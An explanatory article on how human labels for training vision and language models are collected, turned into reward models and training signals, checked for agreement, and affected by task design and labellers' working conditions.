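# Human labels for training vision and language models: how they are collected, checked and filtered

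## What human labels are and how models learn from them

Human labels are answers people give about data, which developers use to train machine-learning models. For example, a person might type "dog" for a photograph or pick the better of two chatbot replies. The model's later behaviour depends in part on thousands or millions of such answers. The people who give them, called labellers, may be crowd workers, contractors, experts such as doctors or programmers, or ordinary users of a product. Image recognition relied on human labels well before chatbots did, and many of the methods for checking labels come from that field.

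### Kinds of label

The simplest label is an image class, one word from a fixed list, such as "dog" for a photograph of a dog. When developers also need to know where something is, the labeller draws a box around it, such as a rectangle around each cyclist in a street scene, or traces its outline.

Language models brought in labels that are not chosen from a fixed list of categories. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example prompt "Write a story about a wise frog". A labeller can write the story, which then serves as the label. A labeller can also rate a model's story, as OpenAI's contractors did on a scale from 1 to 7 for overall quality. Or the labeller can pick the better of two model-written stories. This is called a preference judgement, and it sometimes comes with a strength, such as "slightly better" or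 "much better". Preference judgements suit tasks for which nobody can write down the rule for a good answer. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), training on human feedback arose from such hard-to-specify problems.

### From class labels to a classifier

A classifier learns through many small corrections. It takes in the pixels of an image and gives each class a probability, perhaps 60% for dog, 30% for wolf and 10% for fox. The training program then computes a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the labelled class. The loss is about 0.51 if the labeller typed "dog" and about 1.20 if the labeller typed "wolf". The program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss, then goes on to the next image.

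This procedure does not check the label against what the photograph shows. If the picture shows a dog and the labeller typed "wolf", the program adjusts the model towards "wolf", and the adjustment is larger the higher the probability the model had assigned to "dog".

Models learn from boxes in much the same way, with a loss that grows as the model's rectangle differs more from the labeller's. For written answers, the model predicts the labeller's text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The loss is the same logarithm, with the whole vocabulary as the list of classes.

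### From choices to a reward model

A choice between two outputs does not fit this scheme directly, because it belongs to a pair, and a developer usually wants a score for a single output. The usual bridge is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 and that statisticians have used to rank sports teams. If outputs A and B have scores rA and rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

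Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1.39 in A's favour raises that to 80%, and a gap of 4.6 raises it to 99%. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the gap.

Developers train a reward model on preference judgements so that it scores outputs as labellers would. They typically start from a language model and fit it with a final layer that outputs a single number. They run the model once on the prompt with A and once on the prompt with B, then put the two scores into the formula to get the probability of the labeller's actual choice. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) shows that this amounts to training a classifier with two classes, "A wins" and "B wins". With a gap of 1.39 between the scores in A's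 favour, the loss is 0.22 if the labeller chose A and 1.61 if the labeller chose B. If 80 of 100 labellers choose A, a gap of 1.39 minimises the total loss, so the size of the gap reflects how lopsided the choices were.

In practice, hardly any pair gets a hundred labellers. Sun and colleagues contrast a chatbot leaderboard, which used the formula to rank 130 models from more than 1.7 million comparisons, with reward-model data, where each output typically appears in only one comparison. Reward models can work with so few comparisons because they compute the score from the text itself, so what they learn from one pair carries over to similar ones. Developers have also tried to get more information from each labeller. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank four to nine outputs at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Llama 2's developers also used the strength of each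 preference, requiring a wider gap between the two outputs' scores when the preference was stronger, but Lambert notes that they dropped this for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

The formula rests on assumptions that papers on reward models seldom state. According to Sun and colleagues, it assumes that every output has a fixed true score for its prompt, that each labeller perceives that score with a personal bias added, and that the differences between these biases follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal one. A gap of zero between two scores can therefore mean either that everybody finds the outputs equally good or that people are firmly divided over which is better. Sun and colleagues also argue that developers who only want to pick the best output could do without the formula, because they need the scores to be in the right order but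 can ignore their exact size.

### What RLHF and direct preference optimisation do with the choices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that a reward model scores highly. OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues described in March 2022. A team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned its GPT-3 model on them. The contractors then ranked model outputs for 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained the reward model on the rankings. The last step used no new human labels. The language model answered prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores. A penalty for drifting far from the fine-tuned version was meant to limit overoptimisation, in which the reward model's scores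 keep rising while the real quality of the answers falls. Labellers preferred the outputs of the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert treats RLHF as one of several training stages, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. He reports that model-written answers have largely replaced human-written ones in fine-tuning, but that the leading laboratories still see their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

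Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model itself on the same choices, without a reward model. It widens the gap between the probabilities of the output the labeller chose and the one the labeller rejected. The loss has the Bradley-Terry form, but in place of a score it uses a measure of how much more probable the model makes an output than it did before training. Both probabilities often fall, with the rejected output's falling further. Lambert interprets the published comparisons as slightly favouring reinforcement learning, but developers widely use DPO because it is much simpler.

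In their standard forms, both methods give a considered choice and a random click the same weight.

### Where bad labels come from

Labels go wrong for at least five reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another. The most familiar reason is carelessness. Tired or bored labellers answer without making the effort needed to judge the item, and in the extreme case they answer at random. This can happen without bad intentions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, expect people to drift into answering randomly to save effort whenever nobody monitors the work.

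Labellers who try to do the job well can still make mistakes. One who cannot follow a proof, for example, has to judge it by how it looks. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models trained on data that people and language models curated together, warns that labellers may lack expertise in some mathematics and coding problems. On pairs with an uncontroversial answer, people working without AI tools matched the project's reference labels 81% of the time, while language models under human guidance matched them 87% of the time. On contestable pairs, people matched them 76% of the time and the models 77%. The reference labels also came from people, so these figures measure agreement with earlier labellers, not necessarily correctness.

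Some honest mistakes are systematic errors, which, unlike random errors, favour a particular kind of answer across many items. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two examples: longer answers look more helpful than they are, and labellers prefer a wrong answer because it is fluent.

In undeclared AI use, a labeller pastes the item into a chatbot and submits its answer as their own. The label may be accurate, but it is a model's judgement when the developer paid for a person's. Labellers who use the same chatbot will also tend to repeat the same errors.

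Other labellers give wrong answers deliberately. Liu and colleagues cite a theoretical study by Hao and Duan in which labellers misreport their preferences to shift the combined result towards their own interests. Such labellers may read every item carefully and so pass an attention test.

The remaining source is the lack of a settled preference to report, which can affect even an attentive, competent and honest labeller. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) consider this common in judgements about values.

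### A two-state model of effort

Carelessness is the easiest of these to put into numbers. Liu and colleagues model a labeller as someone who is always in one of two states. With probability t the labeller judges the item properly, and otherwise the labeller flips a coin. If a share p of attentive people prefers A, then

P(A chosen) = t × p + (1 - t) × 0.5

If attentive people prefer A 80% of the time and t is 0.7, labellers choose A 71% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71).

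Carelessness of this sort pulls every result towards 50% but never past it, so with enough labels the majority still favours the right output. However, a reward model that fits the 71% exactly learns a score gap of only 0.90, instead of the 1.39 it would have learned from attentive labellers. The gap shrinks more for clear-cut pairs. Even if every attentive person prefers A, the share choosing A cannot exceed 85% when t is 0.7, so the gap cannot exceed 1.73.

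Real inattention may not look like this. The model uses the same t for every item, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification, so a labeller is as likely to flip a coin on an obvious pair as on a hard one. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) offers a second model, which keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but multiplies the score gap by an effort level between 0 and 1. The two models hardly differ on the 80% pair, where an effort level of 0.7 gives 73% instead of 71%. But for a pair on which 99% of attentive people choose A, the first model predicts that 84% will choose A and the second predicts 96%. The second seems closer to a labeller who skims, since a skimmer still notices a plainly absurd answer, while the first fits one who has stopped reading.

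The assumption that inattentive labellers guess at random is a more serious worry. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a labeller's state during the work distort preference labels systematically. Suppose that inattentive labellers always choose the longer answer instead of guessing, and that B is longer. With t still at 0.7, an 80% preference for A shrinks to 56%, and a 60% preference for A shrinks to 42%, so B wins. More labels from the same people would not help, because the errors no longer cancel out.

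### Why a preference is harder to check than an image class

The correct label for a photograph of a dog does not depend on who is looking. If the photograph is blurred or also shows a cat, a careful second look or an expert can usually settle the matter. Preferences typically have no true label, as Liu and colleagues point out, because people may legitimately want different things. Lambert illustrates the difference by contrasting a choice between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish with the question of who is president of the United States.

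The two-state model shows how much this matters for catching careless work. If attentive people name a clear photograph correctly 98% of the time, the list has ten classes, and t is again 0.7, labellers will give a wrong class about 28% of the time, and about 95% of those wrong answers will come from inattention. A wrong class is therefore strong evidence of carelessness. On the pair where 80% of attentive people prefer A, labellers choose B 29% of the time. Of those 29 percentage points, 15 come from coin flips and 14 from people who read both outputs and liked B better, so a vote for B is only slightly more likely to be careless than sincere.

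Some preferences can be checked as readily as an image class. If one output solves an equation and the other gets it wrong, the right choice is known, so developers can mix such pairs with ordinary items as gold questions, whose answers they already have. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably rest on stable preferences. Liu and colleagues estimated, partly with reward models, how attentive people would divide over the pairs in four preference datasets. Only one dataset had a clear winner for most pairs. The closer a pair comes to an even split, the harder it is to tell a careful labeller's choices from random ones.

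## Designing the labelling task and choosing the labellers

Developers can make evenly split pairs rarer before labelling starts. They choose the question, the format, the labellers, the instructions and how many times to ask, and the right choices depend on what the labels are for.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three purposes labellers can serve, which papers on RLHF tend to conflate. Labellers may extend the developers' own judgement to cases the developers have no time to judge. They may supply evidence about something the developers don't know, such as whether a proof holds or what most people find offensive. Or they may have authority as representatives of the wider population, so their decisions stand even where the developers would have decided otherwise.

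Whom to hire depends on what the labels are for. A developer that wants labellers to apply its own judgement should look for people who label as it would. Checking proofs requires mathematicians, while finding out what the public considers offensive requires a cross-section of the public, who need no special skill. If the labels are meant to have authority, they must come from a random or representative group, and Coyne finds it implausible that a single labeller has that authority.

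The purpose of the labels also determines how to interpret agreement between labellers. Agreement is a good sign if they are supposed to converge on a fact or on the developer's view, but a survey of a divided public should produce disagreement.

### What to ask

Labellers have to guess at whatever a broad question leaves unspecified. While building InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at first asked contractors whether an output was "potentially harmful". They dropped the question because answering it required too much speculation about how customers would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected class.

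Overall preference is also a broad question, since one answer may be more helpful and the other safer. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers judge helpfulness and safety separately and compared the results with a single overall choice. Raw agreement was 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety, against 61.7% for the overall choice. The workers also agreed with the researchers more often when they judged the two separately. The two goals still conflict after the split, but the developer now has to choose a balance during training, instead of each labeller settling it silently in their own way. Coyne recommends this kind of split because the developer may want its own policy extended on one dimension and the public's view on another.

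Two versions of a question that look equivalent can produce different data. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic had workers chat with a model that offered two replies at each turn. In one set of conversations the workers picked the more helpful reply, and in the other they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful one. Picking the more harmful reply ranks a pair just as well as picking the less harmful one, but each conversation continued from the chosen reply, so the second set drifted towards harm. Bai and colleagues believed this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and advised others to have workers steer towards the better reply.

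Developers also have to decide whose requests the labellers judge. Most InstructGPT prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so contractors had to infer what the customer wanted, and OpenAI told them to skip prompts whose task was very unclear. Anthropic's workers wrote their own messages, so they knew what they meant, but people paid to invent requests may not ask for the same things as real users.

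### Verifying images and choosing between them

Labellers for ImageNet, a dataset used to train many image classifiers, judged whether a photograph belonged to a given category instead of naming what it showed. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) took the categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and gathered candidate photographs for each category from web search engines. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw a batch of candidates with a definition of the category and marked the ones that fitted.

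Checking a proposed label is easier than naming the category, because workers don't have to recall one dog breed among thousands of categories. But a worker who sees only one proposed category may accept an image that belongs to a similar one. For example, a worker asked whether a photograph of a husky shows a malamute may say yes because "husky" isn't listed as an alternative.

Developers of image generators need preference judgements. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected them from users of a web app. A user typed a prompt, saw two generated images and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the user kept choosing until they moved on to another prompt. The dataset has more than 500,000 choices over about 35,000 prompts.

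In this design, the person who wanted the picture judges it. But the researchers had little control over who took part, and people who use image generators in their spare time may not share everyone else's taste. Consecutive choices also share an image, so ten of them provide less information for training a reward model than ten choices between unrelated pairs.

In *HPSv3*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) assembled a larger set of 1.17 million comparisons. They mixed real photographs with images from older and newer generators to cover a wide range of quality, and had several people vote on the same pair. Strangers' votes can show how well most people think an image fits the words of a prompt, but strangers can't judge whether it matches what the prompt's writer had in mind.

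### Ratings, comparisons and separate criteria

Developers of reward models mostly collect comparisons because they think people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to place one answer on a scale. Two labellers may also give the same answer different scores because they use the scale differently, and comparisons remove that difference. But a comparison doesn't record how good either answer is, so a labeller who prefers A to B may think both are excellent or both are useless.

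*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added comparisons to HelpSteer2, an Nvidia dataset in which labellers had rated each output on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Labellers compared the two outputs for each prompt, said how much better the preferred one was and wrote down their reasons. This gave 7,118 pairs. Reward models trained on either the ratings or the comparisons did about equally well on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model scores the better of two outputs higher. The best model was trained on both kinds of label and scored 94.1%.

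A test with human labellers a few months later also found no clear winner between ratings and comparisons. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) took 720 items from Anthropic's 2022 data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, and recruited 33 people from a graduate computer science course to label them. Two people labelled each item, each using both formats at different times. For ratings, they scored one answer at a time from 1 to 5, and for comparisons, they chose A, B or neither and said whether the difference was small or large. They were told to judge "quality", which the instructions deliberately left undefined.

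| How far two labellers agreed | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa on the scores | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Same verdict (A, B or neither) | 54% | 59% |
| Opposite winners | 14% | 19% |

In the ratings column, the winner is the answer with the higher score. Weighted kappa measures agreement corrected for chance and penalises small disagreements less than large ones. Comparisons produced more identical verdicts than ratings did, but also more direct contradictions, partly because two equal ratings count as a tie.

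Individual labellers were not very consistent between formats either. Their ratings gave the same verdict as their comparisons 60% of the time and the opposite verdict 12% of the time. The items labellers disagreed on most when rating were mostly different from those they disagreed on most when comparing, with an overlap score of 0.25, where 1 means identical sets. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that ambiguity depends more on the design of the task than on the item, which may go too far. Nobody did the same format twice, so some of the mismatch could be ordinary inconsistency that would have appeared on any second attempt. Still, a developer who discards "ambiguous" items based on one format may be discarding items that would look clear in the other.

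Asking labellers to rank several outputs, as InstructGPT's contractors did, is a cheaper way to get comparisons. But all the pairs in a ranking come from one reading of one prompt, so a single misunderstanding can corrupt many of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled such pairs into the dataset as separate labels, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, meaning that it learned the training pairs too closely. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

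Labellers can also score separate criteria before they give an overall preference. *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) tested this on 200 pairs of creative texts, split at random into two groups. Three labellers ranked the first group directly. For the second group, labellers first scored each text for how well it followed the request, expressiveness, readability, richness of content and logic, then gave an overall preference. Agreement on the overall preference was about 5 percentage points higher in the second group. The extra scoring slowed the work by only about 10%, because labellers spend most of their time reading.

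That is worthwhile if the gain is real, but the experiment was too small to be sure. With 100 different pairs in each group and agreement around 65%, the standard error of the difference is itself close to 5 points. Labellers who have just scored the same five criteria will also tend to agree because the developer has told them what to look for. This is useful if the developer wants its own standard applied, but if the aim was to learn what readers enjoy, the criteria may have kept some of that out of the labels.

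### Whom to hire

OpenAI and Anthropic chose labellers in nearly opposite ways in 2022. OpenAI used a screening test to hire contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), researchers labelled a small amount of data themselves, measured how often each candidate agreed with them and kept those who agreed most. In Coyne's terms, this treats labelling as an extension of the researchers' judgement. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI also wanted labellers who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, but a test of agreement with researchers can detect that sensitivity only to the extent that the researchers have it themselves.

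Bai and colleagues at Anthropic spot-checked workers' writing instead of filtering workers by agreement. They guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also be better judges of the replies, and writing was easier to check than choices. They started with US-based Mechanical Turk workers who held the platform's "master" qualification. They then reviewed the roughly 20 most prolific, who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept a list of those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They added workers from Upwork after similarly light vetting, and banned a few people for very poor work. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work as well as a smaller dataset with more checking.

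Anthropic's researchers later found that they agreed with their workers only about 63% of the time, which they called poor compared with OpenAI's results. Such low agreement is a problem if the workers were meant to stand in for the researchers, but less so if they were meant to contribute their own views. Even then, 20 people who happened to be prolific on one platform are a small group. The variety in this dataset probably comes more from the conversations than from the range of people judging them.

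Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired a second group of labellers from the same suppliers, without giving them the screening test, to see whether other people would like the model's answers. These unscreened labellers agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, and the screened ones 72.6%. This suggests that screening did not make labellers more consistent with each other, though it may have made them more consistent with the researchers. Neither company trained otherwise identical models on labels from screened and unscreened workers, so neither project tested the bet on diversity.

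Later open datasets have moved towards specialist labellers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 40,000 comparisons covering general chat, science, programming and several languages. Nvidia recruited separate pools of labellers for the specialist subjects. At least three people judged each item independently and gave written reasons, and the team removed items on which their judgements differed too much. Matching people to subjects addresses the mistakes that even careful labellers make when they don't know the subject. Removing items is more debatable, because it discards sincere disagreement along with mistakes.

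How a platform pays affects who does the work and how they do it. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour. Mechanical Turk workers, who earn by the task, were much faster and supplied about 80% of the data. When some models responded more slowly than others, workers told Anthropic through a chat channel that their earnings would suffer, and Anthropic raised the rate. If Anthropic had not set up that channel, the workers would probably have hurried instead.

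### What to tell the labellers

Instructions can consist of rules, examples or both. In an early OpenAI experiment, reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues sent Scale AI written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had made themselves. The researchers agreed with the labellers only 38% of the time on the sentiment of text and 46% on summaries. Labellers were picking the best of four outputs, so guessing would have given 25%. Ziegler and colleagues noted that many of the outputs were similar, with no unambiguous best choice, which also made it hard for Scale AI to check the work.

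OpenAI trained InstructGPT's contractors when they joined, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. Agreement was much higher than in a project three years earlier, but InstructGPT also used different tasks and measured agreement between labellers, so the training can't explain the whole increase.

Labellers need instructions for some conflicts they can't settle themselves, such as whether to reward an answer that complies with a customer's harmful request. OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so evaluators judged the finished model by a different standard from the one used to train it.

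Anthropic kept its instructions short and mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, but it did tell them that "lying isn't helpful". Workers still often preferred replies with broken web links, which they could have checked with one click. Anthropic had not expected much fact-checking, and an instruction to reward honesty has little effect if the task gives people no time or reason to check facts.

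Small changes in wording also alter what a label means. In Coyne's examples, a labeller asked "Which best fits company policy?" will try to think like the company, while one asked "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" will guess at other people's reactions instead of reporting their own. Questions about what the system should be allowed to produce invite the labeller to decide. If a dataset mixes such questions, its labels don't all measure the same thing, even if every labeller answered carefully.

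### How many labels to buy for each item

ImageNet varied the number of votes it collected per image because some categories are harder to judge than others. Workers need fewer votes to agree that a photograph shows a cat than to agree that it shows a Burmese cat. Deng and colleagues had at least ten people vote on each image in a sample from every category, and used the results to estimate how far to trust a given set of votes in that category. For each remaining image, they kept collecting votes until their confidence passed a threshold.

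A simplified example shows why this saves money. Suppose each worker is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent. A majority of three is then right 90% of the time, and a majority of five 94%. A developer who stops as soon as one answer is two votes ahead also gets 94%, but needs only 2.9 votes per image on average, because most images need only two.

The saving depends on the question having a right answer. If attentive people split 60 to 40 between two chatbot replies, collecting votes until one reply leads by two takes 3.8 votes on average and picks the less popular reply 31% of the time. The extra votes are useful only if the developer records how they split, rather than just the winner.

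Buying just one label per item can also make sense for preference judgements. A budget of 30,000 labels can cover 30,000 pairs once or 10,000 pairs three times. The larger set gives the reward model more kinds of request to learn from, and errors on one pair can partly cancel against labels on similar pairs. Anthropic's chat format tends towards single labels, since the worker in the conversation makes the choice and moves on. But a single label can't show whether another person would have made the same choice. A developer can get some of the benefits of both approaches by buying one label for most items and several for a random sample, which is enough to estimate how much labellers disagree.

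Other teams have labellers discuss the items they label. For his full dataset, Quan assigned two people to each item and had them discuss it until they reached a consensus; the pairs had agreed 74% of the time on average. Discussion is good at catching slips, such as a misread prompt. But the more confident person's opinion can become the consensus, and the finished dataset then doesn't record the disagreement.

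### The labour market in 2025 and 2026

Labellers now include highly paid specialists as well as generalists who compare two chatbot replies for a small fee. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) describes how companies such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors, some for hundreds of dollars an hour. Mercor hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, and offered dermatologists up to $250 an hour and poets up to $150. Journalists do similar work, judging whether a model's text is clear, accurate and well structured. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* likens this to editing.

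Much of this work consists of writing prompts and rubrics. A rubric is a checklist of what a good answer to a particular prompt must contain. Josh Dzieza explains the demand for rubrics in a 2026 report in The Verge, excerpted by Longreads. Reinforcement learning works well for programming because a computer can test whether code runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. Laboratories therefore pay professionals to write rubrics instead. Other workers write the ideal answers, and others review the rubrics.

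A bad rubric does more damage than a bad preference judgement, because the rubric is used to score every answer the model gives to a given prompt during training, while the judgement affects only one pair of replies. If a lawyer writing a rubric forgets to list a necessary warning, no answer to that prompt is penalised for omitting it. Even an expert who takes the job seriously can introduce this kind of systematic error when short of time.

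Many of these workers say they don't have enough time. Dzieza traces the pressure to the way laboratories buy data. A laboratory finds that its model is weak at chemistry, for example, and orders a batch of data from a vendor, which recruits chemists. After delivery, work stops while the laboratory tests how the data affected the model. The next order may come with new instructions that make each task slower, but the vendor has already estimated the cost, so it cuts pay or pushes people to work faster. One retail expert told Dzieza that the target time for a task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, and that she turned to chatbots for help. Mercor ended a video-tagging project for Meta that paid $21 an hour and invited the project's workers, about 5,000 people, to do the same job for $16 an hour.

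Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a similar case, that of a communications specialist it calls Victoria. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and she and her colleagues got no pay for tasks that ran over. The project's workforce tripled in the same period, so they also had to compete for tasks. Under such a rule, a labeller who stops to check something risks losing the pay for that task. In the two-state model of effort, this lowers the probability t that a labeller judges an item properly. On a pair where 80% of attentive people prefer A, a fall in t from 0.9 to 0.6 lowers the share choosing A from 77% to 68%.

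Deadlines also distort the time logs that developers might use to detect careless work. Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI. A film worker told Dzieza that he switched the software off while he read instructions, and kept working unpaid after he exceeded the target time, because he feared dismissal. Developers who relied on his logs could mistake a slow, careful labeller for a quick one.

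Withholding pay can bias what people write as well as how fast they write it. A mathematician's account in Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* describes a platform that advertised $50 an hour for writing problems that a model can't solve. Half of the assigned tasks were reviews of other people's problems, at $25 an hour. Writers earned nothing for a problem that the model solved quickly. This rule is meant to produce hard problems, but a model will also "fail" a problem that is ambiguous or has a wrong answer in the key. The writer is paid for those problems too unless a reviewer notices the flaw.

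None of these accounts compares labels from before and after a change in conditions, and people with complaints may be more willing to talk to reporters. Some workers did well, including a playwright who told Dzieza of earning $10,000 a month. Mercor's spokesperson said that many of the complaints came from people who expected a full-time job, whereas the company offers project work that can pause or end at any time. That describes the contract fairly but doesn't address the concern about quality. In an excerpt published by Longreads (2026), the screenwriter Ruth Fowler recounts going through seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026, all of which ended in an abrupt dismissal. Someone who changes projects every couple of weeks has little time to learn what a particular client means by a good answer.

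Unclear standards make this worse. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure and inadequate, unpaid training among the problems of data workers in the United States. Labellers who don't know how a reviewer will judge them have a reason to copy whatever the last reviewer accepted. Their labels may then agree closely for a reason that has little to do with the quality of the answers.

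## Measuring whether labellers agree

Developers rarely know the right answers to the items they send out, so they check labels against each other. Two or more people label the same items without seeing each other's answers, and the developer counts how often the answers match. The shared items can be a small part of the work. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI's labellers chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. Most pairs went to only one person, but 10–20% of each person's questions came from a shared pool.

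### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two labellers give the same answer. It overstates reliability when one answer is very common, because two people who answer "safe" almost every time will match almost every time, whether or not they read the items. Cohen's kappa, published in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o - p_e) / (1 - p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each labeller chose each answer. Multiplying the two labellers' shares for each answer and adding up the products gives p_e. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for anything lower.

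Suppose two people label two sets of 100 chatbot replies as safe or unsafe:

| | Mostly safe set | Evenly split set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say safe | 90 | 46 |
| Both say unsafe | 2 | 46 |
| Only the first says unsafe | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second says unsafe | 4 | 4 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Chance agreement | 88.7% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |

In the mostly safe set, each labeller calls 94 of the 100 replies "safe", so the agreement expected by chance is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.887. The labellers' actual agreement is 3.3 percentage points higher, out of a possible 11.3, or 29%. In the evenly split set, it is 42 points higher than chance, out of a possible 50, or 84%. In practice, the sets differ in how well labellers agree on unsafe replies. When one labeller calls a reply unsafe, the other agrees 2 times out of 6 in the first set and 46 times out of 50 in the second.

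This happens with real data too. In *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023), pairs of labellers gave the same answer for about 95% of app reviews on average, yet kappa was only moderate. The paper treats this as a known paradox of kappa and recommends also reporting raw agreement and Gwet's AC1. AC1's estimate of chance agreement falls when one answer dominates, so AC1 is 0.91 for the mostly safe set and 0.84 for the evenly split one. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), which compares language models acting as judges, also reports raw agreement because one answer dominates many safety questions.

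Whether the low kappa is misleading depends on what the labels are for. A developer training a filter for unsafe replies needs labellers to flag the same replies as unsafe, and here they mostly don't. For that purpose, the kappa of 0.29 is the better guide, because the raw agreement of 0.91 makes the labels look more reliable than they are. A developer who only wants to know how often a second labeller would have changed the label can use the raw agreement.

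The 0.29 is also very uncertain, because it depends on the ten replies that at least one person called unsafe. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about -0.1 to 0.65, compared with about 0.73 to 0.95 for the 0.84. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, James (2026) considers such intervals essential.

### Several labellers, scales and missing labels

Cohen's kappa is for two people who label the same items. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any fixed number of labels per item, which may come from different people. If n people label item i and n_ij of them choose answer j, the agreement on that item is

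P_i = Σ_j n_ij(n_ij - 1) / (n(n - 1))

P_i is the share of pairs of labellers who agree on item i. When three people split two to one, one of the three possible pairs agrees, so P_i is 1/3. The average of P_i over all items replaces p_o, the observed agreement. To calculate p_e, the agreement expected by chance, developers pool everyone's answers, square each answer's share of the total and add up the squares.

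Both statistics treat every disagreement alike, which makes little sense for ratings. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Krippendorff's alpha does the same and also allows for any number of labellers and for items that some of them skipped:

α = 1 - D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between labels for the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between labels drawn from the whole dataset. For classes, the disagreement between two labels is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. For ratings, developers can use the squared difference, so the disagreement between a 1 and a 5 is sixteen times that between a 1 and a 2. In the mostly safe set, D_o is 0.08 and D_e is 0.113, which gives an alpha of 0.29.

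When two labellers choose between classes, alpha and Cohen's kappa are only approximately equivalent, and only if the labellers use each answer at similar rates to each other, though James describes the two measures as equivalent. Suppose one labeller calls 30 of 100 items unsafe and the other calls only 10 of those 30 unsafe, and no others. Kappa is then 0.41 and alpha is 0.38, because alpha pools the two labellers' answers before computing the chance level, so the difference in their strictness lowers it.

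The same labels can give different agreement scores depending on the statistic used. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54 and an average weighted kappa of 0.59 for one set of human ratings. Both figures pool several dimensions of quality, which gives a higher value than calculating kappa for each dimension and averaging the results. For example, if nearly every answer is well written but lacks evidence, labellers' agreement that the writing is better than the evidence raises the pooled kappa, even if they can't agree on which answers are better.

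### Boxes and outlines

Two people almost never draw exactly the same box, so developers measure how much the boxes overlap. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the area inside both boxes divided by the area inside at least one of them. If two boxes are 100 pixels square and one sits 10 pixels to the right of the other, the IoU is 9,000/11,000, or 0.82. The same 10-pixel shift between boxes 20 pixels square gives 0.33. The Dice score, twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, gives higher values for partial overlap, 0.90 and 0.50 in these examples.

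In *ChildGaze* (2026), a dataset of children's collaborative behaviour, two labellers' boxes had an average IoU of about 0.89 for faces but only 0.66 to 0.69 for children's hands. The size of the objects probably explains some of this difference.

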